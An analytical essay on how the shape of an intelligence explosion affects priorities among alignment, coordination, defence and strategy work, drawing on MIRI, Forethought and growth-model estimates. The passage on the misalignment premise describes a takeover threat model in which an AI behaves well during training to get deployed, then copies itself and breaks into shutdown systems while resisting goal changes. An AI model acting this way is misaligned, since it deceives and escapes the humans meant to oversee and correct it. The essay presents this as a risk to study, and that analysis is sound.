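# How the shape of an intelligence explosion affects priorities among AI safety interventions

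## The question and the case for putting alignment first

An intelligence explosion is a period in which artificial intelligence (AI) speeds up its own development so much that years of progress take months or less. It may never happen, but many researchers think it likely enough to prepare for. Because money and researchers' time are scarce, they have to be prioritized. An additional grant or year of research could go to roughly four kinds of work: research on making AI systems do what people intend, agreements between AI developers or between states, defences against attacks that AI could make easier, and a better understanding of the strategic situation. Which of these does the most good may depend on how the explosion would unfold.

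The comparison concerns marginal value, meaning the good that one more unit of work does given what others will do anyway. A field can matter enormously and still gain little from another person this year, for instance if future AI systems that are far better equipped will soon take over the work.

### Four uses for a year of work

Alignment means making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, so that they do not act against people. Developers train today's systems rather than programming their behaviour line by line, so nobody can learn a system's aims by reading its code. An alignment researcher might therefore work on interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal workings produce its outputs.

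In its essay *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied alignment for two decades, divides alignment into two problems. Outer alignment is choosing a goal that stays safe when a very capable system pursues it to the limit. Inner alignment is getting any chosen goal into the system at all. MIRI considers inner alignment the more basic difficulty and illustrates it with evolution. Natural selection favored only the passing on of genes, yet people came to crave sweet and fatty food, a craving that tracked good nutrition until junk food was invented. MIRI expects training to leave AI with similarly unpredictable stand-ins for the goal its developers intended.

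Work on agreements aims at commitments that developers or states would not make on their own. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) give the example of a deal between the United States and China in which whichever country gets to the most powerful AI first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Both could gain by signing before they know which of them will be first. Most people would much rather have a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources than a 20% chance of all of it, even though the expected amount is the same, because each additional share is worth less to them than the one before.

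Defensive work reduces the damage an attacker can do, whoever the attacker is. For example, a funder could help protect people against engineered pathogens by paying for indoor far-UVC lamps, which disinfect the air with ultraviolet light, and for stockpiles of advanced protective equipment.

Strategic understanding is research into what is coming and which actions would help. One concrete task is deciding which questions to study first. *Which questions can't we punt?* notes that AI strategy has more open questions than people to answer them, and recommends starting with the questions relevant to decisions people must make before AI can do much of the strategic thinking for them.

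### From Good's machine to the present idea

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In a lecture at IBM, Good (1959) imagined a machine that could design well enough to start work on a better machine. He thought an "explosion" would then clearly follow, and people would hand every problem of science and technology over to machines. He thought the result might be utopia or extermination, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

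Good also thought that a mechanical brain would probably be of little use until it came close to some critical size, so the world would pass very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many superb ones. He therefore set special value on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, because this work would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. Good had thus offered, within a single page of typescript, one reason to work on the machines' goals and another to work on the shape of the explosion.

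A few years later, in a passage that later writers quote, Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, those could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded in the paper, *Speculations concerning the first ultraintelligent machine*, that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*). The proviso is a short statement of the alignment problem. Good nevertheless wanted the machine built. He wrote in the paper's opening line, quoted on organism.earth, that human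 survival depends on building one early, and he thought it more likely than not that someone would do so within the twentieth century.

The current idea of an intelligence explosion is closer to a growing workforce than to Good's idea of one machine designing its successor. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe AI systems that can replace human researchers, run in very large numbers, and find better algorithms, better training data and better ways of getting useful work from existing models. Those discoveries produce more capable AI researchers, which make further discoveries. Because this loop runs through software, it could in principle continue without new computer chips. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, adds two slower loops, one through better chip technology and one through making more chips. Whether any of these loops would sustain itself,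 and how fast it would run, is an empirical question.

People living through such a process may not recognise its start, so MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a marker, such as the point at which AI does half the labour of machine learning researchers. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work. As a lower bound, MIRI asks readers to picture a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, each doing roughly two centuries of thinking every week. Takeoff is the period of an intelligence explosion, during which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it.

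Two intelligence explosions that end in the same place can differ in their speed and length, in the order in which capabilities arrive, and in how far AI has already changed the world when they start. This debate calls these three features the explosion's shape. To show how speed affects decisions, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century running ten times faster. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to reply to Khrushchev's ultimatum. Technology may speed up like that, but human thought and institutional calendars mostly will not. The order of capabilities can vary too, since AI that can check other AI systems for hidden aims might arrive before or after AI that can help design a pathogen. When the explosion starts, governments might be much as they are now, or they might have spent years living with AI advisers, mass unemployment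 and new weapons.

### The argument in four premises

A common view among people who expect superintelligence is that humanity will either fail to align AI and lose control for good, or succeed and use AI to solve everything else. If so, most of this variety is irrelevant. MacAskill and Moorhouse, who oppose this view, call it "all or nothing". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing from 2011 and Beth Barnes's from 2021 as sources for it. With the assumptions about timing that make it strongest, the argument has four premises.

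1. Superintelligence will arrive soon after AI automates its own development. (Depends on the shape: this is a claim about speed.)
2. If that superintelligence is misaligned, nothing else matters. (Does not depend on the shape.)
3. If it is aligned, it can solve the remaining problems. (Depends on the shape in part: the problems must wait until it exists.)
4. Little else will have changed beforehand. (Depends on the shape: this is a claim about the state of the world at the start.)

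The conclusion is that one more year of work should go to alignment.

MIRI defends the premise about speed mainly by arguing that nothing special happens at the human level to stop progress there. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Developers can add computing power to an AI by connecting more processors, whereas the birth canal limited how large the human brain could evolve to be. Digital systems are also easy to copy and revise, so an AI that is good at AI research can use that skill to improve its own successors. MIRI infers that AI is unlikely to stay long at the level of the best human scientists.

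The premise about misalignment rests on the danger of AI takeover, in which misaligned AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future. Almost any long-term goal is easier to achieve with more resources, and harder to achieve if the system is switched off or its goal is changed. A capable system that plans well will therefore tend to seek resources and resist shutdown or changes to its goal, even without malice or a survival instinct. In a scenario MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, such a system could behave well throughout training because good behaviour leads to deployment. By the time anyone notices its real aims, it has made many copies of itself and broken into the systems meant to shut it down. After that, a treaty between states or a stockpile of masks would do little to help. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond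 aggressively and soon.

None of these arguments requires a fast takeoff, as their strongest proponents say. In *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, a page accompanying their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that their concerns "do not depend on whether progress is fast or slow". The catastrophe they depict in the book comes from AIs not very far beyond human ability. They worry that any path has to cross a gap between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first ones strong enough that a mistake is final. They also reject the "all or nothing" label, because they think alignment could succeed without being perfect, though an AI that acts well 95% of the time may still cause a disaster. In *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*, Seth Herd says more bluntly that only the match between AI's goals and people's matters, whether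 AI takes a day or a hundred years to outsmart them.

The premise about aligned superintelligence is that we can delegate other problems to it. MacAskill and Moorhouse grant that delegation is often the right plan, and give drug discovery as an example. If AI is about to make the search for new drugs dramatically faster, then someone who looks for drug candidates by hand today helps only in the short period before that AI arrives, because AI will then do far more of the same work. The all-or-nothing view extends this reasoning to nearly every problem, including pandemic defence, the division of power between countries, and the governance of outer space. Whether an aligned superintelligence would be able to solve these problems doesn't depend on the shape of the explosion. But the argument also assumes that the problems can still be solved by the time an aligned superintelligence can work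 on them, and that depends on the order in which dangers and remedies arrive.

The remaining premise, that little will have changed, holds in what *The first type of transformative AI?* (Forethought, 2025) calls a "silent intelligence explosion". AI has modest effects on the world until a breakthrough sets off rapid self-improvement, and superintelligence arrives among institutions much like today's. Forethought agrees that in this scenario it makes more sense to leave most other preparation until superintelligent AI can help, and that preparing to automate safety research becomes especially important. But it says that people who focus only on human-level AI and what follows are making "an implicit bet" on something close to this path, unless they think the same work would be best on the other paths too.

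Forethought describes two beliefs that could justify the bet, without accepting either. One is that progress might be so rapid that other powerful uses of AI have no time to develop and spread. The other is that a given effort might change the outcome more in a silent explosion than in other scenarios, because few others would be working on the danger, the stakes would be extreme, and the strategic background would be fairly easy to predict, since it would resemble the present.

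A little algebra helps to show how the premises combine. Let *p* be the probability that the first superintelligence is aligned and *V* the value of the future if it is, and count a future after AI takeover as zero. The expected value of the future is then *pV*, and a small amount of extra work changes it by about

*V* × Δ*p* + *p* × Δ*V*,

where Δ*p* and Δ*V* are the changes that the work brings about in each quantity. The premise about misalignment is what allows the zero. The premise about delegation makes Δ*V* tiny, because an aligned superintelligence would have fixed the other problems anyway. All that remains is Δ*p*, the change in the odds of alignment. The premises about speed and a quiet start then limit the ways of changing those odds: the early period, the time before AI can do most of the research and strategic thinking that people do today, ends in a world without new AI-based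 tools for negotiation, defence or forecasting, and there is almost no time to build and use such tools once the explosion has begun.

Alignment research is one way to raise *p*, but an agreement to slow down could also raise it by giving researchers more time. The case for putting alignment first therefore also depends on the assumption that a year of alignment research raises *p* more than a year of any other work would.

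MIRI accepts that superintelligence would quickly follow human-level AI and that a misaligned one would be fatal, but it does not make more alignment research the first priority. It estimates that the technical problem could take several generations of researchers. It also doubts that researchers in even a well-funded crash programme could tell a real solution from a lethal one, since too few people can judge the proposals and many have strong incentives to oversell their own. MIRI instead wants governments to build an international "off switch" first. They would identify the developers, track the relevant hardware, confine advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites, and agree in advance on the chain of command for shutting it down.

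## What sets the speed and length of an intelligence explosion

MIRI's argument that nothing stops AI at the human level doesn't establish how long AI would take to get well past it. That depends on the loop in which AI does research that improves AI, and the improved AI then does more research. Progress accelerates if each round takes less time than the last, but the initial speed-up fades if each round takes longer.

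The workforce in this loop could be very large. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate its size from the computing power that one company already has. OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens, or word fragments, a day. On one benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If 500,000 tokens amounts to a day's work, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Leading AI companies now employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that AI with the skill of top researchers would need no more computing power to run than today's systems.

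### Three loops and their delays

The loop can run through software, chip technology or chip production, and Forethought compares the delays in each. In software, the main delay is training a new model, which takes about three months, although developers can improve an existing model much faster by fine-tuning it. In chip technology, manufacturers need many months to fit a new design into their factories and make enough chips to matter. Expanding chip production means building new factories, which takes years.

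AI will probably take over the software work first as well. The work is entirely digital, and AI companies can record their own staff doing it. There is less data to train on for chip research, because chip researchers often learn their skills through apprenticeship and work at companies that don't develop AI. Their experiments also happen in the physical world. To run the production loop without people, robots would have to mine the raw materials, transport them, and build and operate the factories.

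The software loop would be the hardest for outsiders to see because it could run in existing data centres. Developers also use their newest systems internally before releasing them, and Chan and colleagues warn that a company could therefore automate much of its research without anyone outside knowing. The chip loops would involve companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and would require large-scale factory construction, which is difficult to hide.

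The slower loops are also more likely to keep accelerating. Forethought gives rough odds of 50% that progress would accelerate after AI takes over all software research, 75% if AI also takes over chip research, and 90% if it takes over chip production as well. These odds leave out human obstacles such as regulation or war. Software alone might raise effective compute (the amount of hardware multiplied by software efficiency) about a trillionfold before reaching physical limits. Better chip technology might multiply it by another million, and making more chips, powered by energy captured on Earth, by another 100,000.

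If the software loop is weak, an explosion could still come later and more slowly. In one scenario that Forethought considers fairly plausible, all three loops together drive progress that starts at about the 2020–2024 pace and only eventually becomes extremely fast. In another, software quickly improves by a factor of about a thousand, then stalls until progress in chips lets it continue.

### When the software loop speeds up

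Whether the software loop accelerates depends on the returns to research effort, *r*, which is the number of times AI software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If AI does all the research and the stock of chips stays fixed, doubling software efficiency lets the developer run twice as many AI researchers.

If *r* = 2, doubling cumulative effort makes the software four times as efficient, so there are four times as many researchers. The next doubling of cumulative effort takes twice as much work, and four times as many researchers finish it in half the time. If *r* = 1, the number of researchers only doubles, so each doubling of effort takes as long as the one before it. If *r* = 0.5, there are only 1.4 times as many researchers for twice the work, so each doubling takes 1.4 times as long as the one before it.

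In symbols, let *A* be software efficiency and *R* cumulative effort, both equal to 1 at the start. The definition of *r* gives *A* = *R*^*r*. Effort per year is proportional to *A*, so *R* grows at a rate proportional to *A*/*R*, and *A* grows *r* times as fast as *R*. Because *R* = *A*^(1/*r*), the growth rate of efficiency is

*G* = *g* × *A*^(1 − 1/*r*),

where *g* is the growth rate at the start. The exponent is negative for *r* below 1, so growth fades as efficiency rises. It is zero at *r* = 1, where growth stays steady, and positive above 1, where growth accelerates. In that last case *G* rises at the rate (1 − 1/*r*) × *G*², and solving this equation gives the time until progress is ten times faster:

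*t* = 0.9*r* / ((*r* − 1)*g*).

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, uses estimates that the training efficiency of language models roughly triples each year. The starting rate *g* is then the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1.

| *r* | Years until progress is twice as fast | Years until it is ten times as fast | Gain in efficiency by then |
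|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.7 | 4.9 | 1,000,000-fold |
| 1.5 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 1,000-fold |
| 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 130-fold |

A low value of *r* makes the explosion slower and means that it uses up far more of the available improvement to reach a given speed. If software stalled after a thousandfold gain, as in Forethought's scenario, an explosion with *r* = 1.2 would reach at most about three times its starting speed.

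Chan and colleagues estimate that reaching tenfold speed takes about 1.5 years. The formula above gives 2.9 years for their average *r* of about 1.4. Most of the gap comes from the starting rate. They have efficiency doubling every 4.5 months, while the formula's yearly tripling means a doubling every 7.6 months. Using their starting rate in the formula lowers its result to a little under two years.

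The rest comes from splitting *r* into two parts. In the supplement, λ measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The ratio λ/β is *r*, but the growth rate is proportional to *A* to the power λ − β, so the same *r* can produce different speeds. With λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, each doubling of efficiency takes 76% as long as the last, and nine doublings take 17 months. The simple formula is the special case where λ is 1.

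A λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives the standard assumption that λ is at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. On this point at least, 1.5 years looks too short.

### Estimates of *r*

Ho and Whitfill estimated *r* for three fields of AI by comparing gains in software efficiency with the number of published papers, a stand-in for research effort. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. The highest is for language models, with a 90% credible interval of about 1.07 to 3.2. The intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) go down to 0.73 or lower, so the data for these fields don't rule out a loop that fades.

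Ho and Whitfill doubt their own numbers. A count of language papers misses some of the research that improved language models, such as the work in computer vision that contributed to "residual connections". To measure output, they had only an average rate of efficiency growth, so they assumed that progress had been constant. Chan and colleagues add that compute grew quickly over the same years. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives large gains at high compute and fairly small ones at low compute. Estimates of *r* may therefore attribute gains to software that needed more chips, and would then be too high for an explosion in which the number of chips hardly changes. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and including them would raise *r*.

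Ho and Whitfill also tried a measure that does not depend on papers. From 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's spending on compute grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year and its staff at about 0.85. Weighting compute at two thirds, its approximate share of research spending, gives input growth of 1.15. Efficiency grew at about 1.1, so *r* is roughly 0.96, just below the threshold.

The bigger problem is that these inputs include both researchers and the chips they use for experiments, and automation multiplies only the researchers. If labour accounts for only a third of research input, then only a third of the measured *r* counts towards the feedback loop. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 would then fall to between 0.4 and 0.6, and the software explosion would fizzle out. This correction is larger than most of the uncertainty about paper counts, and it depends on how well extra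 thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments.

### Can researchers do without more chips?

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily AI researchers and chips can replace each other, using the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, enough AI researchers can make up for scarce chips by choosing and designing experiments better. If it is below 1, extra researchers end up waiting for experiments to run, and an explosion would require new ideas to get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

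Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. Whitfill and Wu looked at how far AI companies shifted from people towards compute in response, and estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which is comfortably high enough for an explosion. They then repeated the estimate assuming that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models. Such experiments have become more expensive as those models have grown, even though chips have become cheaper. This time the elasticity was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and if it is zero, more researchers without more experiments would add nothing.

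We can't tell from the data which of the two answers is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute throughout, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and they say the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

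Knowing whether small experiments predict what works in large models would settle the matter. Developers already extrapolate from very small training runs to some extent, and Chan and colleagues think more research could improve the method. Ho and Whitfill propose direct tests, such as giving researchers randomly assigned compute budgets and measuring how much they discover.

A compute bottleneck could leave room for very fast software progress or for hardly any speed-up, depending on how poorly researchers substitute for chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a common formula with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.83. Unlimited superintelligent researchers would then speed up software progress by at most a factor of about 30, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about twelve days. If researchers and chips start with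 equal weight, the same formula with an elasticity of 0.5 allows only a doubling of speed.

Data could run short too. Internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028, according to Chan and colleagues. In mathematics and programming, models can instead learn from whether their own attempts succeed. This method suits AI research, because an AI can test whether a change to a training program helps. It works less well in biology, where the feedback often has to come from a laboratory.

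### Tasks that only people can do

The calculation of *r* above assumed that AI does all the research. Until it does, the remaining human work limits the pace of research, and running more copies of the same AI helps little. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better software. Greater efficiency yields more AI research from each chip, and greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. Because the tasks depend on one another, even a million copies have to wait for people to do any essential task the AI can't. Yet existing estimates of *r* for AI research measure gains in efficiency. A developer might make large efficiency gains and still get no explosion until its models become more capable.

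*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that such bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if automation moves fast enough. Its model links several research sectors, so that a discovery in one makes the others more productive, and higher economic output funds more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, growth becomes infinite within six years when AI does all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors. Real growth cannot be infinite, but the result suggests that modest automation outside software can have a large effect. The paper lacks data on which tasks will take longest to automate.

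### Some research takes time

Adding researchers doesn't always speed up research. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a training run includes calculations that have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more runs side by side, but they do not shorten each run. Researchers also need to divide up the work, avoid repeating each other and learn from each other's results. AI researchers could be much better at this than people, since a new copy can start with everything its predecessor knew. But the number that can work usefully at once would still be limited, and raising that limit is itself a research problem.

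The usual models don't limit how much progress additional researchers can make in a given time, so enough researchers could produce any amount of progress in five minutes. In Trammell's model, the outcome depends on how fast tools for coordinating research improve. If they improve as fast as the number of researchers grows, the usual result stands. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than the technology itself, the explosion still happens, but later. If they barely keep up with the technology, automation raises the speed of progress once, and the speed then stays roughly constant. Nobody has measured which of these cases applies to AI research.

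Ord reaches a related conclusion by looking at the generation time, the time each cycle of the loop takes. He uses a toy model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose AI systems doing research double the speed of computers in two years. They now think twice as fast, so they manage the next doubling in one year, the one after in six months, and reach infinite speed after four years. This happens only because the generation time shrinks towards zero. If each generation takes at least some fixed time, such as a month to train a new model, speed never becomes infinite, however much each generation improves on the last.

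Ord thinks such a floor is very likely, and describes an explosion in three stages. The growth rate climbs as AI takes over the research, settles at a high but steady level once generations can't get any shorter, and then drops as AI approaches some ceiling.

Luuk (2026) argues in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* that the time needed to test ideas limits the speed of progress. In a simulation, an agent that always picked the best available hypothesis finished in about 9 units of time when each test took one unit, and about 900 when each took a hundred. Better judgement reduces the number of tests needed but doesn't make each test faster. Luuk accepts that this constrains digital work much less than physical work. The argument is therefore a stronger reason to doubt sudden advances in biology or manufacturing than to doubt a software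 explosion, where the slowest tests are probably long training runs.

### How much of the research AI does now

AI already does a good deal of the research at the companies that build it. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Chan and colleagues report that, by Anthropic's estimate, its model Claude completed 26% of research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Google says it uses AI to some degree in almost all work that involves writing code, doing technical design or coming up with research ideas.

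These shares do not translate directly into speed. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would require AI to do 90% of the work instantly. Some of Claude's 26% may be work that nobody would have done otherwise, in which case the gain is smaller.

OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days, and models that score well on benchmarks don't always make people more productive. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines self-sustaining acceleration as the threshold at which AI can keep speeding up its own progress without more human labour or training compute. Drawing on this work, Chan and colleagues judge that AI companies have not reached the threshold but are probably getting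 close.

The length of the tasks AI can complete gives a rough idea of when an intelligence explosion might begin. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures this length, called the time horizon, by how long the tasks take a human expert. It doubled about every seven months at first, and about every three months since 2024. If the faster trend continues, AI will complete projects that take an expert several months by mid-2028. Ord warns that an AI could have an infinite time horizon, because it never makes a mistake on the kinds of computer task in the test, and still be worse than people at learning on the job or coming up with original ideas.

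### How much time there would be

The case for putting alignment first is weaker if people have a long period with AI systems good enough to help with agreements, defence or strategy. In the simple model, most of that period comes early. For any *r* above 1, 56% of the time progress takes to reach ten times its starting speed passes before its speed has doubled. If *r* = 1.5 and efficiency triples each year, the first doubling takes about 16 months, and going from five to ten times the starting speed takes just over three months. A project that needs a year of negotiation or construction would have to begin near the start.

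That calculation assumes that progress still runs at today's speed when AI takes over the last of the research. A sudden switch from thousands of human researchers to millions of AI ones could make progress much faster from the first day. If progress were already five times faster, reaching tenfold speed would take three months instead of 2.5 years. If AI instead takes over task by task, some of the acceleration happens while people still do part of the work, and they have capable AI helpers for longer before the fastest part. The difficulty of automating every task makes a gradual takeover more likely, though a single breakthrough in capability could remove several bottlenecks at once.

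If a shortage of compute pushes the effective *r* below 1, the software burst fades and further acceleration requires more chips. People would then have years to use the AI already developed, and governments could see the chip factories being built. If training time is the tighter limit, the number of model generations matters more than the number of months. Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would take 17 months to become ten times faster. That is enough time for five or six training runs of three months each, so a developer would have about that many chances to examine a newly trained model. Developers who found ways to improve models without retraining would get less warning.

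A feedback loop can leave little time to respond even if it never accelerates. Ord notes that a single tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year. Tools for defence or forecasting could improve at the same pace if developers chose to build them, but during the five years it might take to negotiate a treaty, AI would advance by fifty years' worth of progress.

People living through an intelligence explosion may not be able to tell how much time they have. Ord shows that returns measured over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion unless one already knows the form of the relationship, because strong growth later can make up for weak growth now. He suggests requiring the leading developers to report their generation times. Chan and colleagues propose that developers also report how they divide spending between staff, experiments and AI researchers, which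 would improve estimates of *r*. Until such figures are available, a plan to use AI for safety work during the explosion has to allow for anything from a few months to many years.

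## Which effects of AI arrive before the explosion

The speed of an intelligence explosion determines how much time people have once it begins, but what they can do in that time depends on what AI has already changed. Two explosions could each take 18 months to reach ten times their starting speed and still call for different preparations. Suppose the first begins in a world like today's, where rival governments have no AI system that both trust and few officials have relied on an AI forecast. The second begins after governments have used such systems routinely for years. By then, AI has also put many people out of work, and voters have replaced the government over it. Someone preparing for the first world would want safety research that can start at once, because 18 months is too short to build trust in new institutions. In the second world, a plan to use AI in treaty talks might succeed,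 but a plan that depends on one sympathetic minister might fail because the minister has lost office.

In *The first type of transformative AI?*, Forethought lists nearly twenty large effects that AI could have first, including mass unemployment, an energy shortage, faster medical research and more centralised control of armies. It then sketches three paths to show how the order of these effects changes what is worth doing. The paths are illustrations, and in reality several changes would probably build up at the same time.

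### Three paths

In a silent intelligence explosion, people face superintelligence with roughly the tools they have now. Forethought thinks that, besides preparing to automate safety research, it may be worth preparing a coordinated slowdown to lengthen the critical period. Most other work can wait if the first superintelligent systems are safe and aligned.

On the second path, the turbocharged economy, AI takes on increasingly ambitious tasks across many industries before the explosion begins. Research speeds up in most fields but still needs people. Society learns by trial and error to handle AI agents that have roughly human ability and carry out long tasks on their own. Many people lose their jobs while others become billionaires or trillionaires.

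By the time superintelligence is near on this path, AI is a much bigger political issue, different groups may hold power, and governments may have fallen behind private companies. Forethought therefore recommends learning how to direct huge amounts of automated labour towards good purposes, making contingency plans in case governments can't keep up, and creating safeguards against a private group taking over a government. It also becomes more realistic to pursue plans that need serious political will. The boom could leave society richer, more experienced with AI and more willing to pay for safety, or it could bring unrest, secretive rule by small elites and wars over new weapons. Legal and technical rules for AI agents, and work to keep power balanced between people, would make the better outcome more likely.

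On the third path, which Forethought calls "epistemics first", AI first changes how people form beliefs (their epistemics), make decisions and coordinate. Companies build AI into the background of search, social platforms and workplaces, where it increasingly determines what people see and trust. As superintelligence approaches, people who use the right systems understand the strategic situation better than anyone can today. They could avoid major blunders, and very large groups may be able to reach agreement.

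For this path, Forethought recommends laying the groundwork for ambitious coordination and giving less priority to plans that rely on today's ways of reaching collective decisions. It also calls for ways to measure which AI advisers deserve trust, because assistants could mislead millions of people at once. In 2026, Forethought published a series of design sketches for such tools.

Even accurate tools could do harm. In a forum discussion of the article, one commenter worried that a government with authoritarian tendencies might get them first and use its superior strategic insight to make its power permanent, without deceiving the public. Lizka, a co-author, agreed that the outcome depends on who gets access as well as on how the tools work. Another reply pointed out that better coordination could help a small group collude against everyone else. The outsiders would have a strong incentive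 to stop the collusion, but they could do so only if they saw it coming and could coordinate themselves.

### The record up to December 2026

Mathematics has changed more than we would expect at this stage on any of the three paths. According to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), the leading AI systems are now superhuman at solving open problems. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. In October, OpenAI had released results on 372 open problems, including full solutions to 63% of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that the computing for each problem cost very roughly $100 to $1,000.

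Coding and security have changed quickly too. AI now writes most of Anthropic's code, and in the summer the company used its model Claude Mythos Preview to find cryptographic weaknesses, a search that cost $100,000 in computing (Willison, 2026, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*).

AI's effects are much less visible in the wider economy. Output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, barely above the average of 2.2% a year since 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), finds that AI has had a small effect on economy-wide productivity so far. Productivity growth picked up in recent years, but mostly before generative AI spread. Most firms use AI lightly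 or not at all, and the effects on employment are small and mixed, with some signs of change among people early in their careers. The economists did most of this analysis in June, before the largest mathematical results. Productivity then grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020. That could be an early effect of AI, but a single quarter is weak evidence, and the Bureau first estimated the rate at only 3.6%.

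Building AI has affected the economy more than using it. Business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7% in the third quarter, and investment in computers and related equipment at 37.4%, according to the first estimate (Rainey, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, 2026). The United States imported much of that equipment, so the net contribution to US output was more modest (Econbrowser, *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3*, 2026). Carollo and colleagues find that demand from data centres has pushed up some prices enough to raise headline inflation.

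The information sector may be an exception. The FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that output per worker there rose 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.17% in the whole economy. That is also above the sector's own average of 7.68% a year since 2010. However, the sector employs only 1.8% of workers, and it includes data centres as well as publishing, broadcasting and telecommunications. Some of the gain may therefore come from selling computing power to AI companies, which would be weak evidence that AI makes other work more productive.

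Economically, all this looks most like the silent path. The strongest systems also appear inside AI companies before anyone else can use them. In May, for example, OpenAI disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points, using an internal model that the public could not access (*Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Quanta Magazine, 2026).

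The silent path doesn't fit the events of 2026 well, because on that path AI has modest effects until a sudden breakthrough. AI companies have announced their results publicly, and AI has taken over their research bit by bit. The turbocharged path doesn't fit much better, because on that path research accelerates alongside growth in many industries. In 2026 AI overtook the specialists in mathematics, where results have few immediate uses. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knows of no direct practical implications of OpenAI's October results, but has no doubt that some of the ideas would prove useful once mathematicians understood them. People's ability to absorb new ideas may now limit the value of those ideas more than AI's ability to produce them does.

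There are also early signs that AI's effects on epistemics could arrive first. According to Forethought, about a billion people used chatbots weekly by late 2025. Millions of them may now use AI to check facts or weigh decisions. But we can't tell from the number of users whether their beliefs have become more accurate or whether governments make better decisions.

### Is it reasonable to bet on the silent path?

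The case for betting on the silent path rests on rapid progress and leverage, meaning how much an effort can change the outcome if a given scenario is the real one. Forethought finds neither reason very compelling but doesn't think the bet is clearly wrong. It suspects the silent path gets too much attention because a world like today's is easier to picture than a transformed one.

In response to the concern about rapid progress, Forethought argues that existing systems already seem close to being able to bring about important changes. Technologies rarely improve in one large jump, so AI somewhat weaker than the systems that start an explosion should already be able to change a lot. People can also adopt a technology quickly once it is good enough. Smartphones and automatic translation each went from niche to widespread in less than a decade. Some tools need few direct users. For example,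 journalists could consult an AI forecaster and pass its predictions on to their readers. Tools can also spread through services people already use, as spam filters did when email providers added them.

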